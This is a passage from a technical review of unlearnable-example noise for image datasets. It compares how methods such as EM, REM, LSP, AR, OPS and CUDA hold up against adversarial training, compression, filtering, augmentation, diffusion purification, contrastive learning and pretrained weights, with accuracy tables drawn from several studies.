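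REM and EM have the same noise budget, but in Liu and colleagues' test at 2/255, accuracy was 29.01% with REM, 58 points lower than with EM. The size of the noise therefore cannot explain the difference, which depends on how sensitive the useful signal in the noise is to small changes.

Fang and colleagues' account of non-robust features can explain this. Ordinary surrogates may produce noise that a network detects through features whose link to the label reverses after a tiny change to each pixel. A search over such small changes could then make the noise an unreliable guide to the label, even with most of it still in the image. Fang and colleagues apply this explanation to both families, but it fits EM better than LSP, because the size of LSP's noise relative to the radius is enough to explain its failure.

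### CUDA and the problem of larger changes

The results of Sadasivan and colleagues show that CUDA largely keeps its effect under adversarial training, although Fang and colleagues list it among the methods that adversarial training defeats. Sadasivan and colleagues trained four networks at a radius of 4/255. The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Clean data | EM | REM | CUDA |
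|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 | 44.40 |
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 86.48 | 65.23 | 42.98 |
| Wide ResNet | 91.21 | 90.05 | 48.39 | 53.02 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 82.44 | 81.48 | 45.95 |

CUDA outperforms REM on three of the four networks. Its largest advantage is on DenseNet-121, probably because its filter recipe uses no surrogate that could match the target poorly. REM's result on this network also depends on the random seed, but CUDA would still lead by almost 19 points against the best REM result that Fang and colleagues obtained.

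The ranking is less clear on other datasets. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 38.68% with CUDA, 41.66% with REM and 66.62% with clean data. On CIFAR-100, REM lowered accuracy more than CUDA, to 27.10% compared with 34.34%, while clean data gave 64.50%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues' min-max-min method also lowered accuracy by about 21 points more than CUDA.

At a radius of 8/255, CUDA's lead over REM is much clearer, with accuracy at 32.85% for CUDA and 78.71% for REM. The radius again equalled REM's noise budget. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report the accuracy of adversarial training on clean data at this radius, but the three other papers that do so for ResNet-18 give figures between 80.59% and 85.18%. REM therefore gave little protection, while CUDA lowered accuracy by roughly 50 points.

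CUDA's accuracy falls further to 19.32% at 16/255, but much of that drop comes from adversarial training itself rather than from stronger protection. Liu and colleagues' clean model reached only 60.15% at this radius, so the drop due to CUDA is about 41 points, slightly less than the 45 points at 4/255. These comparisons across papers are approximate because the groups trained their networks differently.

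Sadasivan and colleagues also tested CUDA with the trainer's changes limited by length. Accuracy was 39.05% at a radius of 0.25, 51.19% at 0.5 and 51.14% at 0.75. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test, models trained on clean data reached 84.75%, 81.19% and 77.01% at the same radii. CUDA therefore loses some of its effect as the radius grows, but far less than AR, which had no effect left at 0.5.

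#### Is this a fair counterexample?

CUDA contradicts the claim as Fang and colleagues state it, since they name CUDA and attribute its weakness to its design. But CUDA does not show that pixel-level noise of the usual size can resist adversarial training. Its average change to a colour value is nearly three times the largest change that EM and REM allow, and adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 can undo less than a fifth of that average change.

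Sadasivan and colleagues chose blur for this reason. Clipping CUDA to 8/255 removed most of its effect even under standard training, so the clipped version would probably do no better under adversarial training. Liu and colleagues left both versions out of their adversarial-training test. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* ranks CUDA as the most robust method of its kind, but notes a trade-off between image quality and strength of effect.

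The form of CUDA's changes may matter as well as their size, because the trainer's usual search does not match that form. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore built a version of adversarial training that searches over filters instead of changing pixels separately. For each class, the trainer looks for the filter that most raises the model's loss when applied to the blurred images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.05% with 3-by-3 filters, 46.21% with 5-by-5 filters and 38.48% with 7-by-7 filters.

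This suggests that searching over filters helps the trainer no more than searching over pixels. But CUDA's designers also designed this attack, and they chose CUDA's blur strength partly because images with that much blur withstood the attack. An independent attempt to break the method would be more convincing.

### OPS and shortcuts that the search cannot reach

Adversarial training fails against OPS, which changes only one pixel per image. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a radius of 8/255 and a ten-step search. The model reached 82.72% accuracy with clean data and 83.02% with EM noise, but only 11.08% with OPS, lower than the 15.56% it reached with OPS after standard training.

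Robustness explains this result if we define it relative to the altered training data. Turning a black pixel white changes it by its full range, and adversarial training's search, with radius 8/255, can move it back by only 3% of that range. The pixel is therefore an extremely robust feature of the altered images. Adversarial training also discourages the network from using faint patterns in the rest of the image, which probably makes the network depend on the pixel even more.

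OPS contradicts the later paper by Fang and colleagues, which includes it among the methods with an inherent weakness. Tao and colleagues' theorem does not cover OPS at this radius, because OPS changes the pixel by far more than the usual limit per colour value.

Wu and colleagues offer the related explanation that adversarial training weakens signals spread across the whole image but has little effect on local ones. Adding augmentations that disturb local regions raised accuracy somewhat, to 24.60% with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and to 44.86% with RandAugment, which applies random image transformations. Both figures are at least 40 points below the corresponding results for clean data. When Wu and colleagues combined OPS with EM noise, adversarial training alone gave 10.61% accuracy.

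Tao and colleagues showed the same principle with a different shortcut. They used images that combine a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half is enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks use only the digit, so their accuracy falls to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the digits are random. An earlier attempt to fix this used adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy remained at 49% to 52% on three networks.

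Tao and colleagues instead let the search change the digit completely and kept the photograph fixed. The same three networks then reached 89% to 91% accuracy with random digits. Adversarial training had removed the shortcut, but only because the researchers knew where it was and chose the search to target it. This is a problem for the second step of the claim, because adversarial training favours whatever survives the changes in its search, whether that is the object in the photograph, a digit above it or a single bright pixel.

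### What the defence costs the trainer

Adversarial training used as a precaution against unlearnable noise lowers accuracy even if the dataset is clean. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18% in Tao and colleagues' test and from 94.01% to 82.72% in Wu and colleagues' test. At 4/255, Fang and colleagues measured drops of about 5 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the ImageNet subset.

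The best radius depends on the noise, which the trainer cannot see. In Liu and colleagues' table, 2/255 is best against EM, 4/255 against LSP and 8/255 against REM. Always choosing 4/255 would recover most of the clean images' accuracy with EM and LSP but less than half of it with REM. Checking accuracy on clean images would help the trainer choose, but a trainer with many clean images would have less need for the protected ones.

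Better versions of adversarial training can reduce the loss of accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested one called FAT, which introduces difficult changes gradually. At 8/255, it reached 87.43% accuracy on clean data and 87.78% with random class patterns, about two and three points higher, respectively, than ordinary adversarial training. With surrogate noise, its accuracy ranged from 84.22% to 88.98%. They also warn that adversarial training can widen differences in accuracy between groups, which overall test accuracy would not reveal.

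Adversarial training with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as much computation as standard training. Standard training runs each image forward and backward through the network once per update, and the search adds ten more runs. Fang and colleagues trained each target model for 40,000 updates on batches of 128 images, which requires about 5.1 million runs with standard training and 56 million with adversarial training.

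The extra 51 million runs are about four times what TAP needs to make its noise for all of CIFAR-10, and about an eighth of what REM needs. An owner who uses LSP or OPS spends seconds on the noise, while the trainer must repeat the search for every new model. Liu and colleagues regard this as a practical victory for PIL, even though their noise lowers an adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 3 points at 4/255. However, a company with large computing resources may accept slower training in exchange for data that it could not otherwise use.

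## How both kinds of noise fare against other defences

Adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training, so a trainer has good reason to try a defence that takes less. Most of the alternatives change the images before or during training, and each removes a particular kind of signal, such as fine detail, colour or a fixed pattern for each class. Others change how the network learns. If pixel-level noise were weak because it is unrelated to the content of the images, these defences should defeat it more easily than they defeat surrogate noise.

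### Compression and greyscale

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that ordinary image compression defeats much of this noise. Its defence converts the images to greyscale, compresses them as JPEG files or reduces the number of colour levels. Across 12 generators, it restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.73%.

JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $q$:

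$$\hat c=q\cdot\operatorname{round}(c/q).$$

With $q=20$, a strength of 45 rounds to 40. Noise that raises the strength to 49 has no effect, because 49 also rounds to 40, but noise that raises it to 53 changes the result to 60. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people notice less, and they grow as the quality setting falls. At quality 50, the usual brightness table has a step of 16 for the even tone and 99 for the finest pattern.

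Smooth noise survives this rounding better. Suppose the noise changes every pixel in a block by 4.6, the typical size for LSP and AR at a length of 1. If all the pixels shift in the same direction, the whole change goes into the even tone, which moves by $8\times4.6\approx37$, more than two steps. If the signs vary at random, the change spreads over all 64 patterns at about 4.6 each, and rounding removes most of it.

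Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one weighted sum:

$$g=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B.$$

Noise that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes $g$ by only 0.04. Converting to greyscale therefore removes signals that depend on colour differences and keeps those that depend on brightness.

Liu and colleagues tested both filters on eight generators. They also tested channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue layers at random. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy, in percent, on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

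| Noise | Kind | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 | Greyscale | Channel shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 90.99 | 87.87 | 83.90 | 88.84 | 91.99 |
| LSP | pixel-level | 26.17 | 34.72 | 79.34 | 82.79 | 73.04 |
| AR | pixel-level | 53.53 | 86.53 | 83.35 | 38.38 | 14.25 |
| PIL | linear surrogate | 35.26 | 50.87 | 76.71 | 17.01 | 10.88 |
| EM | ordinary surrogate | 25.75 | 55.12 | 80.94 | 89.15 | 57.64 |
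| NTGA | kernel surrogate | 41.57 | 63.48 | 74.64 | 70.55 | 56.21 |
| TAP | ordinary surrogate | 20.10 | 78.69 | 83.14 | 19.38 | 13.56 |
| SEP | ordinary surrogates | 12.18 | 83.08 | 82.43 | 9.61 | 9.80 |
| REM | robust surrogate | 67.21 | 82.85 | 82.79 | 69.35 | 64.37 |

Of the two pixel-level generators, AR is more vulnerable to JPEG compression and LSP to greyscale. JPEG at quality 50 brings accuracy on AR to within two points of clean data but leaves LSP at 34.72%, the lowest figure for that defence. Both kinds of noise had the same norm in this test, so the difference must come from their form. LSP noise consists of even coloured patches, while AR values change from pixel to pixel and follow a separate rule in each colour channel. Shuffling the channels moves these rules without damaging them, but greyscale mixes them, which may be why greyscale weakens AR and shuffling does not.

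Surrogate noise also varies in which defences it withstands. EM loses its effect in greyscale, as LSP does, while TAP and SEP withstand greyscale but fail under JPEG. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes this difference to how long the surrogate was trained. Slightly trained surrogates produce smooth, low-frequency noise, and fully trained ones produce finer noise. So whether a generator uses a surrogate does not reliably predict which defence will work, although the surrogate's training does affect this.

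REM fits neither group, since both filters undo most of its effect. At quality 90, the mildest compression tested, accuracy was already 67.21%, compared with the 42.84% that Liu and colleagues obtained by adversarial training at a radius of 4/255. REM withstood adversarial training at that radius better than the other generators did, but it was also the most vulnerable to light compression.

Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024) repeated several of these tests in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*. They found the same contrasts between LSP, AR and TAP but very different figures for EM (87.82% under JPEG at quality 50 and 69.29% in greyscale), so EM's place in the ranking is uncertain.

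When images are compressed at quality 10, accuracy hardly depends on which generator made the noise. In Meng and colleagues' test, it was between 82.79% and 85.08% for EM, REM, TAP, LSP, AR and OPS, compared with 85.22% for clean images compressed in the same way. The trainer doesn't need to know anything about the noise or run a search during training. However, the compression degrades the images, which lowered accuracy on clean data by about nine points.

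### Filters and augmentations against a single pixel

OPS withstood adversarial training because the trainer's search could barely change its one altered pixel. A median filter easily removes that pixel, because it replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in a 3-by-3 window, and a single extreme value is almost never the middle one. In Meng and colleagues' test, filtering raised accuracy with OPS from 16.53% to 86.86%, close to the 86.64% for clean images filtered the same way. Accuracy after filtering was still only 17.04% with AR, 24.27% with EM and 29.85% with LSP, because their signals cover the whole image.

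A mean filter did not help against OPS, with accuracy at 17.31%. The filter spreads the altered pixel over nine positions at a ninth of its strength, and the network can still detect it.

Cutout was even more effective than the median filter against OPS, with accuracy of 89.73% when the blank squares were 16 by 16 pixels. A square of that size covers any given pixel in at most about a quarter of the images. This removes the shortcut from those images, and a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 is enough to reach roughly 80% to 88% accuracy. Meng and colleagues' figure of 89.73% is much higher than the 24.60% that Wu and colleagues reported with Cutout, so the settings evidently matter. Cutout did not help against LSP, AR or EM.

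Small random changes to the pixels produce the opposite pattern. When Meng and colleagues added random noise to the training images, accuracy with TAP rose to 88.66%, almost equal to the 88.71% for clean data. Accuracy with LSP was only 19.25%, so the pixel-level generator's noise was far more durable against this defence.

### Removing one pattern per class

Orthogonal projection, a defence by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, removes the patterns that a linear classifier can find in the protected images. It needs no clean images:

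1. Train a linear classifier on the protected images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Apply a QR decomposition to $W$. This gives a matrix $Q$ whose ten columns have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the same directions as the columns of $W$.
3. Subtract from every image $x'$ the part that lies in those directions:

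$$x_r=x'-QQ^\top x'.$$

4. Train the target model on the results.

If each image is a clean image plus a fixed pattern for its class, $x'=x+c_y$, the linear classifier will rely mainly on the patterns. When the span of its ten directions contains every pattern, $QQ^\top c_y=c_y$, and subtracting the projection leaves $x-QQ^\top x$. This removes the whole pattern but only the part of the clean image that lies in ten of its 3,072 dimensions.

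In Meng and colleagues' test, projection raised accuracy to 87.99% with LSP and 87.94% with OPS, close to the 90.16% for clean data. LSP noise differs between images, but the images of a class share a vertex from which the classifier can learn a common direction. Accuracy with EM rose to 65.17%. The defence failed against AR (13.03%), TAP (14.74%) and REM (25.83%).

AR predictably resists projection because its noise is not linearly separable. REM also resists it even though its noise is linearly separable, so separability alone is not enough for the defence to work. Noise that differs between images can occupy far more than ten directions, and a network can still learn from the noise that remains after projection. With TAP and AR, a linear classifier also finds little beyond the ordinary content of the images, so projection may remove useful content instead of noise. Projection lowered accuracy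 with TAP by 11 points.

*Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) starts from the difference between LSP and AR, and argues that noise like AR's calls for nonlinear changes to the images. Its method searches for a sequence of three operations from a list of five, including blurring, colour changes and thresholds that turn pixels black or white.

### Sharpening against CUDA

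According to Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, CUDA's average change has a length of 6.63, compared with 1.49 for EM and 0.99 for AR. That size protects CUDA against adversarial training, but the changes all come from blur, which a trainer can counter directly. Kim and Sandoval-Segura do so in four steps:

1. Draw a new sharpening filter for each image. It has a centre weight of about 2.5, four neighbouring weights of about −0.375 and zeros in the corners. Each nonzero weight varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1.
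2. Slide the filter over the image to strengthen its edges.
3. Split the whole image into wave patterns, as JPEG does for its blocks, and keep only the coarsest. For CIFAR-10, they keep the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction, or about 10 by 10 of the 32 by 32 patterns.
4. Turn the remaining patterns back into an image and train on it.

The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images for ResNet-18 after training on CUDA images.

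| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| Random sharpening | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.60 | 50.87 | 42.58 |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |
| None, clean training data | 94.34 | 74.41 | 81.76 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, random sharpening and the removal of fine patterns each do little alone, but together they recover most of the lost accuracy. A blur filter multiplies the strength of each wave pattern in an image by a factor, and these factors tend to differ most between filters for fine patterns, so removing those patterns removes much of what identifies the class. Sharpening then counteracts the blur in the remaining patterns. Because the sharpening is random, images of the same class end up with slightly different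 filters, which raises accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training reached 44.40% on CIFAR-10, so this defence is much better there and needs less computation. On ImageNet-100 it beats adversarial training by less than five points, and accuracy is still only about half the clean figure. Nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-100 comes from frequency filtering, perhaps because the attack's filters are larger there and a 3-by-3 sharpening filter counteracts them less well.

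### Augmentation that targets the shortcut

Filters for one kind of signal are useful only if the trainer guesses that kind correctly. Adversarial augmentation is meant to work without this guess. One such method, UEraser, makes several strongly altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The alterations come from channel shuffling, a cloud-like distortion and a standard collection of random image operations. A version in which the shortcut survives has a low loss, so UEraser tends to select versions in which the shortcut is damaged. The principle is the same as in adversarial training, but the changes can be much larger than 8/255.

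In Meng and colleagues' test, UEraser brought accuracy to 93.16% against AR noise, slightly above the 92.88% for clean data. Accuracy was 85.07% with LSP, 76.21% with TAP, 72.52% with OPS, 63.18% with REM and 45.52% with EM. Here the pixel-level noise fared worse overall, as Fang and colleagues' argument would suggest.

The October 2026 *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* does not reproduce that gap. With a longer training schedule, it reports 83.88% for UEraser on EM, 88.39% on TAP and 89.36% on AR. The apparent weakness of pixel-level noise may therefore depend on how long or how carefully the trainer applies the defence.

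The framework's own method, GAA, replaces UEraser's random draws with a gradient search over up to 18 operations, such as shearing, colour inversion and blur. It works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it.
2. Learn sequences of three operations that raise the surrogate's loss. To make this possible by gradient ascent, apply all operations at each stage, mix the results with adjustable weights and learn the weights.
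3. For the first 50 epochs, apply several of the learned sequences to each training image and use the version with the highest loss. For the remaining 150, apply one sequence at random.

If $T$ is the whole transformation, $f_w$ the frozen surrogate and $\phi$ a set of features from another network, step 2 solves

$$\max_T\;\ell(f_w(T(x)),y)-0.1\,\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2-0.1\,\|T(x)-x\|_2^2 .$$

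The two penalties stop the search from raising the loss simply by destroying the picture.

Searching on EM images gave 80.00% accuracy with EM noise, slightly better than the 77.29% for random choices from the same operations. UEraser did better than both. The learned sequences transferred poorly, reaching 54.95% accuracy with NTGA and 22.10% with AR, compared with 80.28% and 48.01% for random choices. When the search used NTGA images instead, accuracy with NTGA rose to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. For both GAA and random choices, the results listed for TAP are identical to those for EM, which suggests a copying error.

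The framework's paper attributes the poor transfer to linear separability, which EM noise has and AR noise lacks. But in Yu and colleagues' tests, NTGA and DeepConfuse noise were as separable as EM noise, and GAA trailed random choices by 20 points against DeepConfuse. A better explanation may be that the search found operations suited to EM in particular. The paper also argues that a data owner would find GAA hard to anticipate, because noise that withstands one operation may fail against another. This is plausible, but GAA's failure against AR shows that noise can withstand it even when the data owner has not prepared for it.

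### Purification with generative models

Purification tries to restore the original images. One method, D-VAE, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. D-VAE limits how much information the code can hold and trains the network to separate the noise from the picture.

The other approach uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. AVATAR, the defence in *The Devil's Advocate*, first mixes each protected image $x'$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

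$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon,\qquad 0<a<1.$$

A smaller $a$ means more random noise. The trainer adds enough to hide the owner's faint noise but not the objects in the picture, then runs the diffusion model on the noisy image to produce a clean-looking one. The model fills in detail typical of natural photographs, so it is unlikely to restore the owner's noise.

In Meng and colleagues' tests, diffusion purification restored more accuracy than any other defence against EM, TAP and REM, and came within about two points of the best defence against AR and LSP. Accuracy after purification was 90.95% with EM, 90.71% with TAP, 88.49% with REM, 91.57% with AR and 85.69% with LSP, compared with 90.35% for purified clean data. Purification worked least well against OPS, where accuracy was 66.16%, probably because the noise that purification adds masks a faint pattern much more easily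 than a single pixel at full strength.

Purification is difficult for the data owner to overcome, even with Meng and colleagues' own generator. The generator hides a second natural picture in each protected image, with similar hidden pictures for all images of a class, on the theory that shapes survive processing better than textures. Its class-wise version kept accuracy at 10.32% with greyscale, 10.00% with orthogonal projection and 20.52% with UEraser, but diffusion purification raised accuracy to 87.38% and JPEG at quality 10 raised it to 83.98%.

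The drawback of this defence is that someone must first train a diffusion model on suitable clean images. That is easy for common subjects but may be difficult for specialised data such as medical scans.

### Contrastive training

All of these generators tie their noise to labels, so a trainer can weaken it by learning without labels first. Contrastive training makes two random alterations of each image, such as different crops or colours, and trains the network to give them similar features. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of the two versions of image $i$, a typical loss is

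$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j')/\tau)},$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and $j$ runs over the images in the batch. The loss is low when the network can tell image $i$ from all the others. A signal that 5,000 images of a class share does not help with this, because it cannot distinguish them from each other. After this stage, the trainer fits a simple linear classifier to the finished features.

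Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested EM and LSP noise on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a common contrastive method. EM noise lowered accuracy from 93.79% to 14.74% under ordinary training with labels, but only from 90.04% to 89.79% under SimCLR. LSP noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 88.93%. With another method, SimSiam, accuracy was slightly higher with either noise than with clean data.

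Meng and colleagues extended the SimCLR test to more generators, with a lower clean-data baseline of 74.03%. Accuracy was between 71.42% and 73.33% with the pixel-level generators LSP, AR and OPS, and between 68.59% and 72.01% with the surrogate-based generators EM, TAP and REM. Surrogate noise has a small advantage, but neither kind offers real protection.

A data owner can respond by aiming the noise at contrastive training itself. An earlier method, unlearnable contrastive learning (UCL), lowers the contrastive loss in the way that EM lowers the ordinary loss. It reduced accuracy under SimCLR to 47.78% but left accuracy under ordinary training at 92.86%. Ren and colleagues therefore built a generator, TUE, that adds a term for class separation:

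$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}} .$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s noise patterns from their centre, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of two classes. Lowering this term gives each class its own compact cluster of noise. The term depends only on the noise and the labels, so TUE in effect adds LSP's principle to a surrogate method.

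TUE lowered accuracy to 10.67% under ordinary training, but only to 52.38% under SimCLR and 63.38% under MoCo, both contrastive methods. In each contrastive test, Ren and colleagues made the noise with the same method that the trainer used, which favours the data owner, yet the network still learned a good deal from the images.

### Pretrained starting weights

Most experiments train a network from random parameters. In practice, trainers often start with a network pretrained on ImageNet or another large dataset. This network already has useful image features, so it has less need of a shortcut.

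In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much pretraining helps against the noise by fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 61.82% with EM, 74.46% with REM and 54.20% with LSP, compared with 84.10% for clean data. A randomly initialised network reached 17% or less with each type of noise. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, which supports their explanation that what the network learned in pretraining weakens the noise.

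LSP protected the data better than EM or REM in that test, but with ResNet-50, EM protected it best, at 57.54%, followed by LSP at 65.00% and REM at 85.06%. Pretraining also weakened CUDA in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment.

#### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also keep some pretrained layers fixed. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze different pairs of the four main blocks in ResNet-18 and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 images. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images. The second column appears to be for training from random parameters.

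| Noise | Kind | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| EM | ordinary surrogate | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | kernel surrogate | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| REM | robust surrogate | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| AR | pixel-level | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

The early layers matter most, especially for AR. A small filter can detect AR's rule, but the network cannot learn that filter if its early filters are fixed.

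Wang, Ni and colleagues explain the results as semantic filtering. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while unlearnable noise is relatively stronger in finer ones. Early layers that learned from natural images respond mainly to the coarse patterns, so little of the noise gets through. To measure this, they compared the output of the early layers, $\Phi$, with and without noise:

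$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}.$$

This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on noisy images but stayed low in pretrained networks with frozen early layers. The explanation applies to both kinds of noise and resembles the effect of JPEG compression, which also discards fine patterns. It is incomplete, because smooth noise such as LSP also loses much of its effect on pretrained networks.

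#### BAIT

The obvious response for a data owner is to use a pretrained surrogate. Li, Xu and colleagues tried this with EM and REM, but accuracy was still 59.84% and 56.08%. Their own generator, BAIT, also changes the objective. It uses one noise pattern $\delta^i$ for each class $i$ and solves

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big],\qquad i\neq j.$$

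The right-hand part imitates a trainer who fine-tunes on protected images with correct labels. In the left-hand part, the owner adds the noise of class $j$ to an image of class $i$ and adjusts the noise until the surrogate predicts $j$. The noise must therefore override the features the network has already learned to recognise in the image. EM does not require this, because the image and its noise always indicate the same label.

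The owner solves this approximately by alternating between the two parts. The owner trains a copy of the surrogate for one step, updates the noise against that copy, and then trains the surrogate itself for one step. The wrong class is chosen in three stages: first the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then a random class, and finally the least similar class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.68% with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three.

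BAIT kept accuracy between 14.82% and 22.14% on three other pretrained networks. On ResNet-18, JPEG compression at quality 50 raised accuracy only to 17.12%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, not far below the 73.95% for clean data. BAIT uses one fixed pattern per class, so a single leaked original image would reveal the pattern for its class, as with other class-wise noise. Orthogonal projection, which targets this kind of noise, would be a demanding test.

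#### Shallow semantic camouflage

Wang, Ni and colleagues instead try to get the noise through the early layers. They found that an owner who used the trainer's exact pretrained weights could limit accuracy to 28%, but that it reached 45% or more when the trainer used other weights. Owners rarely know these weights, so the team designed shallow semantic camouflage (SSC) to depend on them less.

SSC trains its surrogate with an added term:

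$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\lambda\,\big\|G(g_\theta(x+\delta))-G(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2 .$$

Here $g_\theta$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the early-layer outputs of the surrogate and of a fixed pretrained network, and $G$ measures how strongly each pair of output channels responds together. The term trains the surrogate's early layers to respond to a noisy image much as the pretrained network responds to the clean one. The owner then computes noise that lowers this surrogate's loss, so the noise has to work on a network whose early layers resemble the trainer's.

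When models started from ImageNet weights and their early layers were frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.96% with SSC, 50.42% with REM, 64.05% with AR and 65.19% with EM. SSC protected the data best of the four, but much less than it did against training from scratch, where accuracy was 12.34%. Pretraining that pushed the early layers to recognise objects raised accuracy with SSC to between 44.95% and 55.29%, depending on how strongly it pushed them.

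BAIT and SSC both need a surrogate because the owner has to simulate the defence to optimise against it. Being able to do this is an advantage of the model-based approach over LSP and AR, but it helps only against defences the owner has foreseen. REM, for example, is weak against JPEG compression.

### Results by defence and generator

Meng and colleagues averaged accuracy over 14 ways of training on CIFAR-10, including two forms of adversarial training. The averages, from strongest to weakest protection, were 39.20% for AR, 41.11% for EM, 45.65% for LSP, 46.82% for OPS, 48.27% for REM and 56.10% for TAP. The ranking mixes model-free and model-based methods.

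The table shows ResNet-18's percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for each defence. EM, REM and TAP use surrogates, and the other four are pixel-level generators. A dash means the study named in that row listed no result for that generator and defence. Comparisons are most reliable within a row, because training settings differ between studies.

| Defence | Study | Clean | EM | REM | TAP | LSP | AR | OPS | CUDA |
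|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Meng and colleagues | 94.59 | 10.10 | 29.00 | 25.90 | 19.07 | 13.31 | 16.53 | – |
| JPEG, quality 50 | Meng and colleagues | 90.89 | 87.82 | 77.65 | 90.31 | 57.87 | 89.63 | 57.00 | – |
| JPEG, quality 10 | Meng and colleagues | 85.22 | 84.80 | 84.15 | 84.77 | 83.01 | 85.08 | 82.79 | – |
| Greyscale | Meng and colleagues | 92.80 | 69.29 | 69.83 | 26.36 | 82.47 | 34.81 | 16.65 | – |
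| Median filter | Meng and colleagues | 86.64 | 24.27 | 32.80 | 65.12 | 29.85 | 17.04 | 86.86 | – |
| Cutout | Meng and colleagues | 95.00 | 10.00 | 29.42 | 32.69 | 19.87 | 11.35 | 89.73 | – |
| Orthogonal projection | Meng and colleagues | 90.16 | 65.17 | 25.83 | 14.74 | 87.99 | 13.03 | 87.94 | – |
| Sharpening and frequency filtering | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 78.53 |
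| UEraser | Meng and colleagues | 92.88 | 45.52 | 63.18 | 76.21 | 85.07 | 93.16 | 72.52 | – |
| GAA, searched on EM | *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework* | 95.57 | 80.00 | – | 80.00 | – | 22.10 | – | – |
| Diffusion purification | Meng and colleagues | 90.35 | 90.95 | 88.49 | 90.71 | 85.69 | 91.57 | 66.16 | – |
| Contrastive training (SimCLR) | Meng and colleagues | 74.03 | 71.66 | 68.59 | 72.01 | 72.27 | 73.33 | 71.42 | – |
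| Pretrained weights, all layers trained | Li, Xu and colleagues | 84.10 | 61.82 | 74.46 | – | 54.20 | – | – | – |
| Pretrained weights, first two blocks frozen | Wang, Ni and colleagues | 90.54 | 64.93 | 45.76 | – | – | 79.27 | – | – |
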